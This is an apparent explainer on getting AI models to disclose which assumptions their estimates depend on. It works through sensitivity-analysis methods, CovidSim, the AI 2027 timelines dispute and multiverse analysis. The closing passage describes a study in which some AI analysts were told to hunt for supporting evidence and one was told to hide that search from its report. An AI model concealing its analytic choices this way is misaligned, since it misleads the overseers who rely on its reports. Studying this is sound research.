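# Training AI models to disclose the load-bearing assumptions behind their numbers

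## What is a load-bearing assumption, and why ask an AI model to name its own?

A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would materially change the estimate or recommendation that rests on it. The term comes from strategic planning, but such assumptions are just as common in quantitative work. AI models now do a good deal of that work, producing cost estimates, forecasts, financial models and statistical analyses whose results can depend on a few assumptions the reader never sees. A sensitivity disclosure is a model's statement of which assumptions its result depends on, how strongly it depends on them, and what would change the result. It is written for the overseer, the person or system that must decide whether to rely on the analysis.

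Researchers could train a model to write such disclosures, score them against the measured effect of each assumption, and test whether reviewers who read them catch more errors. No published study appears to have done all three. There is evidence on most of the individual steps, but much of it comes from related problems, and how well it applies here varies by step.

### Assumption-Based Planning

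The vocabulary goes back to a US Army planning problem. James Dewar, a mathematician at the research institution RAND, began working on it in 1987 with his colleague Morlie Levin, as he recounts in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Army planners at the time projected current trends forward to a most likely future. In an earlier RAND report with the same main title, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argued that in uncertain times no single future is very likely, and that planners do better to start from the assumptions in an existing plan.

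Under the 1993 definition, an assumption is "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's operations or plans. In the 2002 book, Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which makes sense because the RAND team meant something narrower than ordinary importance. For example, the Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces, but its operations would stay the same if it sometimes fought alone, so the assumption that it would fight with allies did not qualify. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the Army's operating concept would be in serious trouble without them.

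An assumption can be load-bearing without being vulnerable. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar gives the example of planning a restaurant dinner for two. The guest's availability is always load-bearing, because the dinner can't go ahead as planned without a guest. It is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but fairly safe if it is for a spouse's birthday. The dangerous assumptions are those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, especially when nobody has stated them, such as the planner's unexamined belief that the guest likes seafood.

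The method in the book has five steps:

1. Identify the assumptions in the plan.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption to be failing.
4. Devise shaping actions, which help an assumption hold, such as phoning ahead to reserve the table.
5. Devise hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car.

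(In the 1993 version, planners selected the important assumptions in step one and looked for vulnerabilities in step two.) A sensitivity disclosure roughly covers the first two steps and, if it states what would change the result, part of the third.

Most of the difficulty lies in assumptions that nobody has written down. When the RAND team applied the method to a draft Army operating concept, they read the documents, interviewed members of the team behind them, and agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample they print from that list, Dewar and colleagues judge only the implicit assumptions to be arguably important. Dewar tells a similar story about a manufacturing company. In late 2000 the RAND team suggested to its head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. The head of planning was taken aback, and the market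 turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

These anecdotes come from the method's developers, and Dewar concedes that the number of surprises it has prevented is difficult to measure directly. They still give a reason for caution about asking any author, human or machine, what an analysis rests on, because the people who wrote these plans had not noticed what their plans rested on. The method is still used as part of robust decision-making, which Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes as stress-testing strategies over a great many plausible futures.

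The idea needs some adjustment to apply to estimates rather than plans. In *A taxonomy of assumptions*, the second chapter of the book, Dewar defines a planning assumption as a judgement about some characteristic of the future. An estimate can depend just as heavily on a claim about the present or the past, and whether that claim is wrong may have nothing to do with the passage of time. For estimates, the closest counterpart to vulnerability is having a defensible alternative, meaning a different value or choice that a competent analyst could reasonably have used. A reviewer need not spend long on an assumption that has no defensible alternative, even if the estimate depends heavily on it.

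### Kinds of assumption

When a family estimates the cost of a driving holiday, the fuel price they use is a parameter assumption, a value in a calculation. They add up fuel, food and lodging but leave out road tolls. This omission is a structural assumption, a choice about the form of the calculation, including the factors it omits. To estimate the food bill, they average their receipts from past holidays but exclude the year they stayed with relatives. This exclusion is an analytic choice, a decision made while analysing data.

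All of these can be load-bearing, but some are harder to find than others. The fuel price is visible, and anyone can change it. The missing tolls don't appear anywhere. The discarded year may be recorded only in a line of code or in somebody's memory. *Defining uncertainty*, a typology for people who use models to support decisions, distinguishes the location of an uncertainty from its level and its nature, and these assumptions differ mostly in location.

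Official guidance for human analysts treats assumptions and decisions unequally too. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's manual on the quality of analysis, asks analysts to keep an assumptions log that quantifies the effect and reliability of each assumption. It also asks for a separate decisions log that records what each decision was, when and why it was made, and who signed it off, but the description of this log does not mention effect. An analyst could follow both instructions and quantify the effect of the fuel price but not the effect of discarding the year.

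### Caveats, confidence levels and sources

A sensitivity disclosure is easy to confuse with other statements that analysts attach to their results. A general caveat, such as a warning that actual results may differ, is true of every estimate, so it doesn't help the overseer decide what to check. A confidence level expresses how sure the analyst is, but doesn't identify the assumptions the estimate depends on. Two forecasters may give a merger the same chance of going through, with the same low confidence, while one forecast depends on the regulator and the other on the lenders. With a list of sources, the overseer can trace an input but can't tell whether the result would change if the input were wrong.

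*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives US intelligence analysts separate rules for sources, uncertainty and assumptions. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources. They must state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement in separate sentences. They should state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information, and explain what it would mean for the judgement if the assumption proved incorrect.

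That comes close to a sensitivity disclosure, but it leaves out how strongly the result depends on the assumption. The directive covers this in its rule on uncertainty, under which analysts should explain how far a judgement depends on assumptions. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it, and that estimate and the 9/11 attacks prompted Congress to demand regular evaluation of how analysts express uncertainty.

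### Explicit analyses and unwritten estimates

How an overseer can check a disclosure depends on what record the model has left of its analysis. An explicit analysis is written out as code, formulas or a spreadsheet, so anyone can rerun it with different assumptions. A reviewer can change the fuel price, for example, and recalculate the total to see how much it depends on that price. If the total moves a long way and the model had described the fuel price as unimportant, the disclosure was wrong. The reviewer can establish this without knowing how the model works. Formal sensitivity measures extend the same procedure to many assumptions at once.

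An unwritten estimate is a number or choice the model gives without a calculation that anyone could rerun. For example, a user asks how likely a bill is to pass, and the model replies with a probability and a paragraph of reasons, but no spreadsheet cell to change. An observer can run a counterfactual test by asking again with one fact altered and recording whether the answer changes. However, this tests the model's behaviour, and the answer may also change because of the wording or by chance. When the model discloses an assumption behind such an estimate, it is reporting on its own judgement. The Government Analysis Function notes that analysts usually regard AI models as black boxes, systems that turn inputs into outputs by an unclear process, and its guidance for such systems puts more weight on design and on expert validation of the outputs. Whether the model can do better than an outside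 expert depends on whether it has privileged access, meaning information about its own processing that an observer with the same evidence lacks.

Real analyses often mix the two. A spreadsheet may be easy to rerun even though the model simply supplied the growth rate in one of its cells. Rerunning it with other growth rates shows how much the rate matters, but not why the model used that figure or what would have led it to use another. Rerunning also won't reveal a factor the spreadsheet omits, such as the tolls, because someone has to think of the factor before adding a line for it.

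### How a language model produces an analysis

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The model generates text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the user's request and the model's own output. To produce an analysis, a model may first reason in text, then write a program, have a computer run it, take in the result as more text, and write that up for the user. Assumptions enter throughout this process. For example, the model generates a discount rate in the program the same way it generates the rest of the program. When it later lists its main assumptions, it generates the list the same way too. The list may reflect whatever led to the discount rate,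 or it may just resemble the lists that usually accompany such analyses, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

Some researchers would rather not have the language model do the calculation. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, proposes a hybrid in which the language model translates the user's request into a query, a separate model trained on quantitative records does the reasoning, and the language model puts the result into words. The language model would still have to decide what to ask, and its query could omit tolls as easily as a spreadsheet could.

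Developers refine a model after its initial training, in a stage called post-training. Improvements in capability increasingly centre on this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international scientific assessment of that name. In one technique, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair example requests with the responses they want and adjust the model's weights to make responses of that kind more likely. To teach disclosure this way, they might pair each analysis with a correct ranking of its assumptions. The model might then learn to work out what a particular analysis depends on. It might also learn only what such rankings usually look like, such as putting the discount rate near the top for a property valuation, which would work for typical valuations but could fail on unusual ones.

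In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so nobody has to write an ideal response. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check. If it scores only the final answer, training does not directly reward accurate disclosure. If people score disclosures by how convincing they sound, training favours convincing ones. When the analysis is explicit, a program can instead compute the effect of each assumption and score the disclosure against the results.

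### The oversight argument

The case for asking models to name their load-bearing assumptions can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: Overseers cannot check every assumption in the analyses they receive.

Premise 2: Errors in a few assumptions do most of the damage.

Premise 3: The model that produced an analysis may be able to say which assumptions those are.

Conclusion: A disclosure from the model would let overseers spend their limited time where an error would matter most.

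Each premise is an empirical claim that could prove false, at least for some kinds of analysis. Few people who review analyses for a living would dispute that their time is limited. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts under severe time constraints to address the areas of greatest risk first, and to tell whoever commissioned the work about the remaining risks. But this advice is evidence of what practitioners believe, and a proper test would measure how many errors reviewers find in the time they have. The premise might also become weaker if AI reviewers become cheap and reliable enough to check everything.

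The claim that damage is concentrated in a few assumptions has similar support from practice. Dewar holds that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them either not load-bearing or not vulnerable. *Understanding and measuring uncertainty*, the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's guidance for UK government analysts, recommends paying most attention to the major sources of uncertainty. But Dewar's claim is about plans, not estimates, and in some calculations many small errors may add up, or two assumptions that look harmless may do damage only in combination. Rerunning an explicit analysis under defensible alternative assumptions can settle whether damage is concentrated in that case.

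It is much less clear in advance whether the model can pick out the right assumptions. Dewar's planners often could not identify them in their own plans. The premise does not strictly require privileged access, because a model that only reads a finished spreadsheet as a competent stranger would, but faster, could still be useful. Unwritten estimates leave no spreadsheet to read, so the premise requires a good deal more of the model. In either case, a wrong disclosure could be worse than none, because it would lead the overseer to check the wrong things.

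The conclusion also depends on overseers using the disclosure well. Dewar favours telling readers that a list of assumptions contains all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of, because this wording prompts a fresh reader to add something obvious the planners missed. A busy reader might just as easily assume the list is complete and stop looking, and only experiments with reviewers can show how often that happens.

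## How do you measure which assumptions an estimate depends on?

Several standard methods measure how much an explicit analysis depends on each of its assumptions, and they can rank the same assumptions differently. Some require only the formula. Others also require a range for each input, and the methods most relevant to an overseer require specifying the decision that the estimate is meant to inform.

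Suppose a health agency is considering a programme that would screen a town for the early stage of a disease and treat everyone who has it. The agency estimates how many severe cases the programme would avert:

cases averted = population × prevalence × effect = 100,000 × 5% × 20% = 1,000

Prevalence is the share of townspeople with the early stage, and the effect is the share of those people whom treatment saves from severe illness. All three inputs are parameter assumptions, but the agency knows some better than others. It is 90% confident that the true population is within a factor of 1.1 of its figure (about 91,000 to 110,000), that prevalence is within a factor of 3 (1.7% to 15%), and that the effect is within a factor of 2 (10% to 40%). Suppose also that the inputs are independent, so learning one would tell the agency nothing about the others, and that each follows a lognormal distribution,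 which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Each input is then as likely to be more than double the agency's figure as it is to be less than half of it.

### Elasticity and one-at-a-time variation

The elasticity of a result Y with respect to an input Xᵢ is the percentage change in Y for each 1% change in Xᵢ, when the change is small:

elasticity = (∂Y/∂Xᵢ) × (Xᵢ/Y)

Here ∂Y/∂Xᵢ is the slope of the result as Xᵢ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. An analyst can compute it without ranges, using one extra run per input. But the agency's formula is a product, so a 1% rise in any input raises the result by 1%. All three elasticities are therefore 1 and cannot rank the inputs. The population figure, which the agency could more or less look up, has the same elasticity as the prevalence, which may be wrong by a factor of three. Elasticities also describe a formula only near the central values,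 so they don't show whether it behaves differently further out.

One-at-a-time variation accounts for the range of each input. The analyst moves one input to the low end of its range and then to the high end, keeping the others at their central values. With k inputs this takes 2k + 1 runs, or seven in the example. Varying prevalence moves the result between 333 and 3,000 cases, varying the effect moves it between 500 and 2,000, and varying the population moves it only between 909 and 1,100. The estimate therefore depends most on prevalence, then on the effect, then on population. This ranking is easy to explain because only one input changes at a time.

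Changing one input at a time misses what happens when two inputs change together. If prevalence and the effect are both at the low ends of their ranges, the programme averts 167 cases, half the lowest figure from the one-at-a-time runs. The problem gets worse quickly as inputs are added. With three inputs, the possible combinations can be pictured as a cube. The one-at-a-time runs lie on three lines through its centre, and the solid that joins the ends of those lines fills a sixth of the cube. With five inputs, the corresponding share is below 1%.

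### Elementary effects

The statistician Max Morris devised a cheap way round this in 1991 for models with many inputs. The analyst rescales each input so that its range runs from 0 to 1, picks a random starting point, and then changes the inputs one after another by a fixed step Δ, leaving each at its new value before changing the next. Every step yields an elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [Y(X₁, …, Xᵢ + Δ, …, Xₖ) − Y(X₁, …, Xᵢ, …, Xₖ)] / Δ

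The analyst repeats this from several starting points, usually between 5 and 15, and averages the sizes of each input's effects, ignoring their signs. Otherwise, an input that raises the result in some places and lowers it in others could appear to have no effect. A large spread in an input's effects means its influence varies, either because it depends on the other inputs or because the response is curved. With r starting points and k inputs, the method takes r(k + 1) runs, so ten starting points require 40 runs for the agency's three inputs and 1,010 for a model with 100.

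In the simplest version for the example, each step moves one input across its whole range while the others are held at either end of theirs. With the population at 100,000, raising prevalence from 1.7% to 15% adds 1,333 cases if the effect is 10%, but 5,333 if the effect is 40%. The average change is about 3,300 for prevalence, 2,500 for the effect and about 400 for the population. The gap between 1,333 and 5,333 comes from the interaction between prevalence and the effect, which one-at-a-time variation could not reveal.

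Analysts mostly use elementary effects to screen out inputs that hardly matter before using more model runs to study the rest. The method needs a range for each input but makes little use of how likely different values are within that range. It ranks the inputs but doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty comes from each one.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do divide the uncertainty. They divide the variance of the result, which is its average squared distance from its mean. The first-order index of an input is

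Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for a given value of Xᵢ while the other inputs vary. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of Xᵢ. The total index is

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for every input except Xᵢ. It is the share that would remain, on average, if someone found out everything else, and it includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ. An analyst deciding what to investigate would look at the first-order index. For deciding what to ignore, the total index is safer, because an input with little influence alone may still matter in combination.

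The agency can work out its indices by hand. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, so the variances simply add. If the 90% range of an input is a factor of f either way, its log variance is

vᵢ = (ln f / 1.645)²

because a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each side of the centre. The log variances are 0.003 for the population, 0.446 for prevalence and 0.178 for the effect. As shares of the total, they come to about 0.5%, 71% and 28%.

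The agency cares about cases, though, and not about the logarithm of cases. On the raw scale the first-order index for a product of independent lognormal inputs is

Sᵢ = (exp(vᵢ) − 1) / (exp(v₁ + v₂ + v₃) − 1)

which gives about 0.4%, 64% and 22%. These add up to 87%. The other 13% comes from interactions, nearly all of it between prevalence and the effect, because finding more patients averts more cases when the treatment works well. The total indices are 0.7%, 77% and 35%. They add up to more than 100% because an interaction counts towards every input involved in it. Both sets of shares are correct, so even "share of the variance" is ambiguous until the analyst has said which scale it refers to.

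Most models have no such shortcut, so analysts estimate the indices by random sampling. In a common procedure, they draw two separate sets of n input combinations and run the model on both. Then, for each input in turn, they replace its values in the first set with those from the second and run the model again. This takes n(k + 2) runs for k inputs. With n at 1,000, the agency would need 5,000 runs, which is easy for a one-line formula but impractical for a simulation that takes hours per run.

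Sobol indices also require a probability distribution for every input, and they depend heavily on those distributions. Suppose the agency commissioned a survey that narrowed the uncertainty in prevalence to a factor of 1.5 either way without changing the central figure. The effect would then account for 73% of the log variance and prevalence for 25%. This would reverse the ranking, even though the formula and the estimate of 1,000 cases stayed the same.

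The standard indices also assume that the inputs are independent. If treatment tends to work better where the disease is common, prevalence and the treatment effect are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, 31% of the variance in the estimate's logarithm would come from that correlation, and there is no unique way to divide that share between the two inputs.

Another limitation is that variance gives most weight to results far from the mean. In the example, these are mainly the very high results, in which the programme averts many thousands of cases. An agency worried about wasting its money cares more about the low results.

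### Switching values

A switching value is the value of an assumption at which the recommendation changes. To find it, the analyst sets the result equal to the bar for action and solves for one input. Suppose the programme is worth funding only if it averts more than 400 cases. For prevalence,

400 = 100,000 × prevalence × 20%, so prevalence = 2%

which is inside the range of 1.7% to 15%. Prevalence alone can therefore reverse the decision. The switching value for the effect is 8%, just below its range, and for the population it is 40,000, which nobody would believe. Within these ranges, neither can reverse the decision alone.

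If the threshold is 250 cases, prevalence alone would have to fall to 1.25%, or the effect alone to 5%, to reach it. Both values are outside the ranges, so an analyst who varied one input at a time would conclude that the decision was safe. But if prevalence and the effect are both half what the agency thinks, the programme averts exactly 250 cases, and at the low ends of both ranges it averts 167, which would reverse the decision. An analyst can search for pairs like this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 19 inputs there are 171 pairs, and many more combinations of three.

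Switching values take little computation, and an overseer can use them without knowing any statistics. For example, a doctor in the town could dispute the claim "fund this unless you think prevalence is below 2%." But switching values require a decision and a threshold for making it, which many estimates lack. They also don't show how likely an input is to lie beyond its switching value, or how much would be lost if it did.

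### The value of finding out

The expected value of perfect information about one input takes account of both. It is the amount by which a decision-maker would do better, on average, by learning the true value of that input before choosing:

value of knowing Xᵢ = E[ max over d of E(B_d | Xᵢ) ] − max over d of E(B_d)

Here d ranges over the options and B_d is the benefit of option d. The last term is the expected benefit of the option that looks best today. The term before it is the expected benefit if the decision-maker could learn Xᵢ before choosing.

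The bar of 400 can be read as meaning that the programme costs as much as averting 400 cases is worth. Funding then has a benefit of the cases averted minus 400, and not funding has a benefit of zero. The average number of cases averted is 1,368 (it exceeds 1,000 because lognormal distributions have long upper tails), so funding looks best, with an expected benefit of 968 cases. If the agency could learn the prevalence exactly, it would decline to fund whenever prevalence was below about 1.8%. This threshold is slightly lower than the switching value because it averages over the uncertainty in the other inputs. Being able to decline when prevalence is that low is worth about 6 cases on average. Learning the effect exactly is worth about 0.2 cases, and learning the population exactly is worth nothing.

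Prevalence accounts for most of the variance, but knowing it would improve the expected benefit by less than 1%, or 6 cases averted. The agency would probably fund the programme whatever a survey found, so the survey is worth paying for only if it costs less than the value of averting those 6 cases. Knowing all three inputs is worth about 14 cases, more than twice the sum of the values of knowing each one alone, because many of the bad outcomes result from low prevalence and a weak effect together.

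The calculation takes more work than any of the others. It needs distributions for the inputs, a complete list of options and a benefit for each option, and the direct method runs one simulation inside another. Trying a thousand values of one input, with a thousand draws of the remaining inputs for each, takes a million runs.

### A factor missing from the formula

Now suppose that 70% of the patients the programme would treat would have received treatment from their own doctors anyway. The programme makes a difference only for the other 30%, so it averts 300 cases rather than 1,000. If the threshold for funding is 400, the agency should not fund it.

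The formula has no term for treatment elsewhere, just as the holiday estimate had none for road tolls, so nobody could have varied it. Multiplying the result by 0.3 also leaves every elasticity and Sobol index unchanged. The agency could therefore have published a flawless sensitivity analysis of a figure more than three times too high. Even if the analyst had included the factor and set it to zero, its elasticity would have been zero, because changing zero by 1% leaves it at zero.

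Once somebody thinks of the factor, the ordinary tools can measure its effect. The result falls below 400 if more than 60% of patients would have received treatment anyway, and below 250 if more than 75% would have.

### Which assumption is the most load-bearing?

| Measure | Population | Prevalence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cases averted when varied alone | 909–1,100 | 333–3,000 | 500–2,000 |
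| Average elementary effect | 400 | 3,300 | 2,500 |
| Share of log variance | 0.5% | 71% | 28% |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.4% | 64% | 22% |
| Total Sobol index | 0.7% | 77% | 35% |
| Can reverse the decision alone, bar of 400 | No | Yes | No |
| Can reverse the decision alone, bar of 250 | No | No | No |
| Value of knowing it, bar of 400 | 0 cases | 6 cases | 0.2 cases |

Prevalence ranks first on most rows, but other answers can also be correct. Three assumptions tie when ranked by elasticity. With a bar of 250, the answer is prevalence and the effect together. After a good survey, the effect could matter most. If most patients would have received treatment anyway, the most important assumption isn't in the table. These answers are compatible because they depend on the measure, the ranges and the decision. A sensitivity disclosure that names "the most important assumption" without specifying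 all three is hard to use, and anyone scoring it has to specify them first.

The table also shows how much the margins can vary between measures when the ranking stays the same. Prevalence leads the effect by about four to three on elementary effects and by about three to one on first-order Sobol indices. This difference may not matter if the aim is to tell an overseer what to check first, but it matters more if the disclosure has to state how strongly the result depends on each assumption.

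### CovidSim

Real models have far more inputs than the agency's formula, and the analyst has to make choices before measuring anything. CovidSim, developed at Imperial College London, simulates individual people catching and passing on the coronavirus. The UK government relied partly on it when setting its policy in March and April 2020. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) measured how much the model's predictions of deaths depended on its inputs.

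They counted 940 parameters. Many, such as those for vaccination, had no role in simulating this epidemic. With advice from the Imperial team, they tried 60 in exploratory runs, and the 19 that their sampling method selected at least once went into the final analysis. A plain grid with only two values for each of the 19 inputs would have needed 524,288 runs. Their method started coarsely and added runs only for the inputs and combinations that seemed to make a difference. It needed 3,000 runs on a supercomputer for each of two policy scenarios.

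Three inputs accounted for roughly 50% of the variance in cumulative deaths in one scenario and 67% in the other: the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before people with symptoms isolated, and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious). Interactions between inputs accounted for no more than 10% to 20%. This supports the idea that a few assumptions account for most of an estimate's uncertainty, though the evidence covers only parameters, in one model. The result also depends on which parameters were tested, since experts had excluded the other 880 by judgement rather than measurement.

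The ranking of assumptions changed with the question, as it does in the agency's example. The latent period had the most influence in the first weeks, when cases were few and the speed of early growth mattered most, but its influence soon faded. A disclosure about deaths by April would have had to name a different assumption from one about deaths over two years.

The ranges were also partly a matter of choice. Edeling and colleagues varied one household contact rate by 20% either way and remark that they could just as well have used 15%. To depend less on such choices, they also compared the relative spread of the output with the average relative spread of the inputs. CovidSim amplified the uncertainty by a factor of about 3 in one scenario and 2 in the other. In the first scenario, a single run of the current code with standard inputs predicted 9,500 deaths. The average over the uncertain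 inputs was almost double that, and the tail of the distribution reached five or six times the original published figure.

Even so, neither range of predictions captured the recorded deaths well. The indices were conditional on values the researchers had held fixed, including how many people each infected person would infect at the outset and how many intensive-care admissions would trigger restrictions. The two scenarios used different values for these, and their predictions differed greatly. The model also had no explicit representation of spread within hospitals and care homes, much as the agency had no term for treatment elsewhere. Such spread made up a significant part of the UK epidemic, and Edeling and colleagues suggest that omitting it may be one reason the early forecasts were too low.

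This doesn't settle whether the policy advice was wrong. The Imperial report's main message was that the country would need several interventions at once, and Edeling and colleagues point out that the report never claimed to match the coming months' death counts. An input may be load-bearing for the predicted number of deaths but not for that recommendation. Testing this would require computing switching values for the recommendation, which Edeling and colleagues did not set out to do.

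### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They also published a model of when AI companies would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the companies' best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extrapolates the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes, and their central estimate for the next doubling was 4.5 months.

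What happens after that depends on a structural assumption. If growth is exponential, every doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave 45% of the weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Sixteen doublings, enough to get from 15 minutes to about eight years of full-time work, take 72 months at a constant rate but under 37 months with the shrinking doublings. The shrinking doublings never take more than 45 months in total, however many there are, so the predicted horizon becomes infinite at that point.

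The limit depends heavily on the 10%. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the one before, the limit would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the simulations had treated the 10% as certain. The simulations varied other inputs over wide ranges and reported a distribution of dates, so a reader could easily have thought the distribution covered the important uncertainties. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, included uncertainty about the 10% in his next version.

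titotal had a more basic objection to the curve itself. Its limit does not depend on the starting horizon at all. When a Reddit user cut the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date in the simulation was still in mid-2026, although the median was 2035. Here one-at-a-time variation served as a check on the structure of the model, because the result hardly responded to an input that ought to matter.

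The forecasters replied in full in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon, as the nanosecond test does, should also make the next doubling time much longer, because how long a doubling takes depends on how capable the systems already are. That is a reasonable defence, but the original simulation did not link the two inputs, so a user who changed only the starting horizon would get the odd result without warning.

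titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, and the data could not show which was right. Both curves had three adjustable parameters, grew faster than exponentially and fitted about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many different lines fit the data. Their case for superexponential growth was conceptual. They argued that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, which no exponential curve can reach in a finite time. They said they should have given superexponential growth more weight.

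The argument has some force if you accept their definition of the horizon, which compares AI systems with people rather than measuring how hard a task is in itself. But it concerns where the curve must eventually go, and doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or that 10% is the right figure. Lifland's own rough intuitions also suggested that the chosen curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

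The forecasters also accepted several corrections. Fixing one bug that titotal had identified moved the median arrival date by nine months. All the fixes together, including some from another critic and some of their own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Whether such a change matters depends on the decision. Someone who would change career plans at any probability above 20% should do so on either figure, while someone with a threshold of 40% should do so only on the original one.

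The effect of the disputed growth curve differed between versions of the model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the group's replacement model, the old model with median inputs gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth, a difference of 20 months. In the new model, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, found that switching to a pure exponential delayed full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the exponential gave 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because the milestones and some of the inputs differ, but telling readers of the new forecast that "the growth curve matters by 20 months" would have been badly wrong.

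Other assumptions drew much less argument but had large effects. The new model's forecast for the superhuman coder was the end of 2031, about five years later than the old superexponential result. The AI Futures Project attributes about one of those years to the old model leaving out the computing power that research experiments need. It attributes another two to a lower estimate of how much AI systems speed up AI research, which is lower partly because the old model did not properly account for research getting harder as it progresses. "We didn't realize this implicit assumption and have now fixed it," the forecasters write. They had missed it even though they had published their code and offered to pay people who found mistakes.

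In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that disagreement about the curve can lead to "vastly different predictions". It added two other ways of estimating when coding would be fully automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. When the data cannot settle a disputed assumption, it is sensible to add methods that rely on it less. But the same people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from a simplified version of the programmer-speed method before he set his inputs for it.

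## How much do AI-generated analyses depend on choices the reader does not see?

AI models given the same data and the same question can produce estimates with opposite signs, even when reviewers find no serious fault in either analysis. Most of the disagreement comes from analytic choices, such as which records to exclude or which statistical model to fit. Someone who reads a single report learns, at best, which choices the AI made. The report rarely shows the estimates that other choices would have produced.

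### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A multiverse analysis measures how much a result depends on the analyst's choices by running every defensible combination of them and reporting all the results. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe how the analyst lists the decisions, finds legitimate alternatives for each, removes the combinations that make no sense and runs the rest.

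Suppose the family planning a driving holiday spent $480, $520, $600 and $1,000 on food on four past holidays, and $100 in the year they stayed with relatives. They might visit relatives again, so they could reasonably keep that year or exclude it. They could also take the mean or the median, and add 10% for rising prices or leave the figures alone. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 estimates:

| Estimate | Year with relatives | Average | Added for prices |
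|---|---|---|---|
| $520 | Kept | Median | Nothing |
| $540 | Kept | Mean | Nothing |
| $560 | Excluded | Median | Nothing |
| $572 | Kept | Median | 10% |
| $594 | Kept | Mean | 10% |
| $616 | Excluded | Median | 10% |
| $650 | Excluded | Mean | Nothing |
| $715 | Excluded | Mean | 10% |

A specification curve charts such a table by plotting the estimates from lowest to highest and marking under each one the choices that produced it. If the family has budgeted $600, three of the eight estimates exceed the budget, and all three exclude the year with relatives. But if the family had started from the $520 estimate and changed one choice at a time, they would have missed all three, because each requires changing at least two choices together.

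Real analyses involve far more choices. Even with only two options each, 26 choices would produce 67 million combinations, so analysts have to select the ones worth running. Linde and colleagues point out that analysts can also influence the result through this selection, and recommend publicly committing to it in advance.

A multiverse analysis can be reassuring. Linde and colleagues re-examined a finding that countries trading more with China publish more news about it. They varied six decisions, which gave 144 combinations, and every estimate was positive. A reader of the original paper could not have known that the direction of the result would hold across all these combinations.

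### Disagreement between AI analysts

Another way to explore the choices is to give many analysts the same data. In a well-known study of whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 of 29 research teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran this kind of experiment with AI models, using three questions:

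- Do referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? (They reused the data from the 29-team study.)
- Does AI assistance make coding tasks take longer? (The data came from a randomised trial by METR.)
- Do Americans who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely? (The data came from a long-running election survey.)

Each AI analyst received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It cleaned the data, chose a statistical model, wrote and ran the code, and submitted a report. Bertran and colleagues used four models released in 2025, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They gave each analyst one of five personas. One was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The other two were told to search for supporting evidence, and the more extreme of them was also told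 not to mention the search in the report.

The experiment produced 4,946 runs. Another AI model audited the full transcript of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

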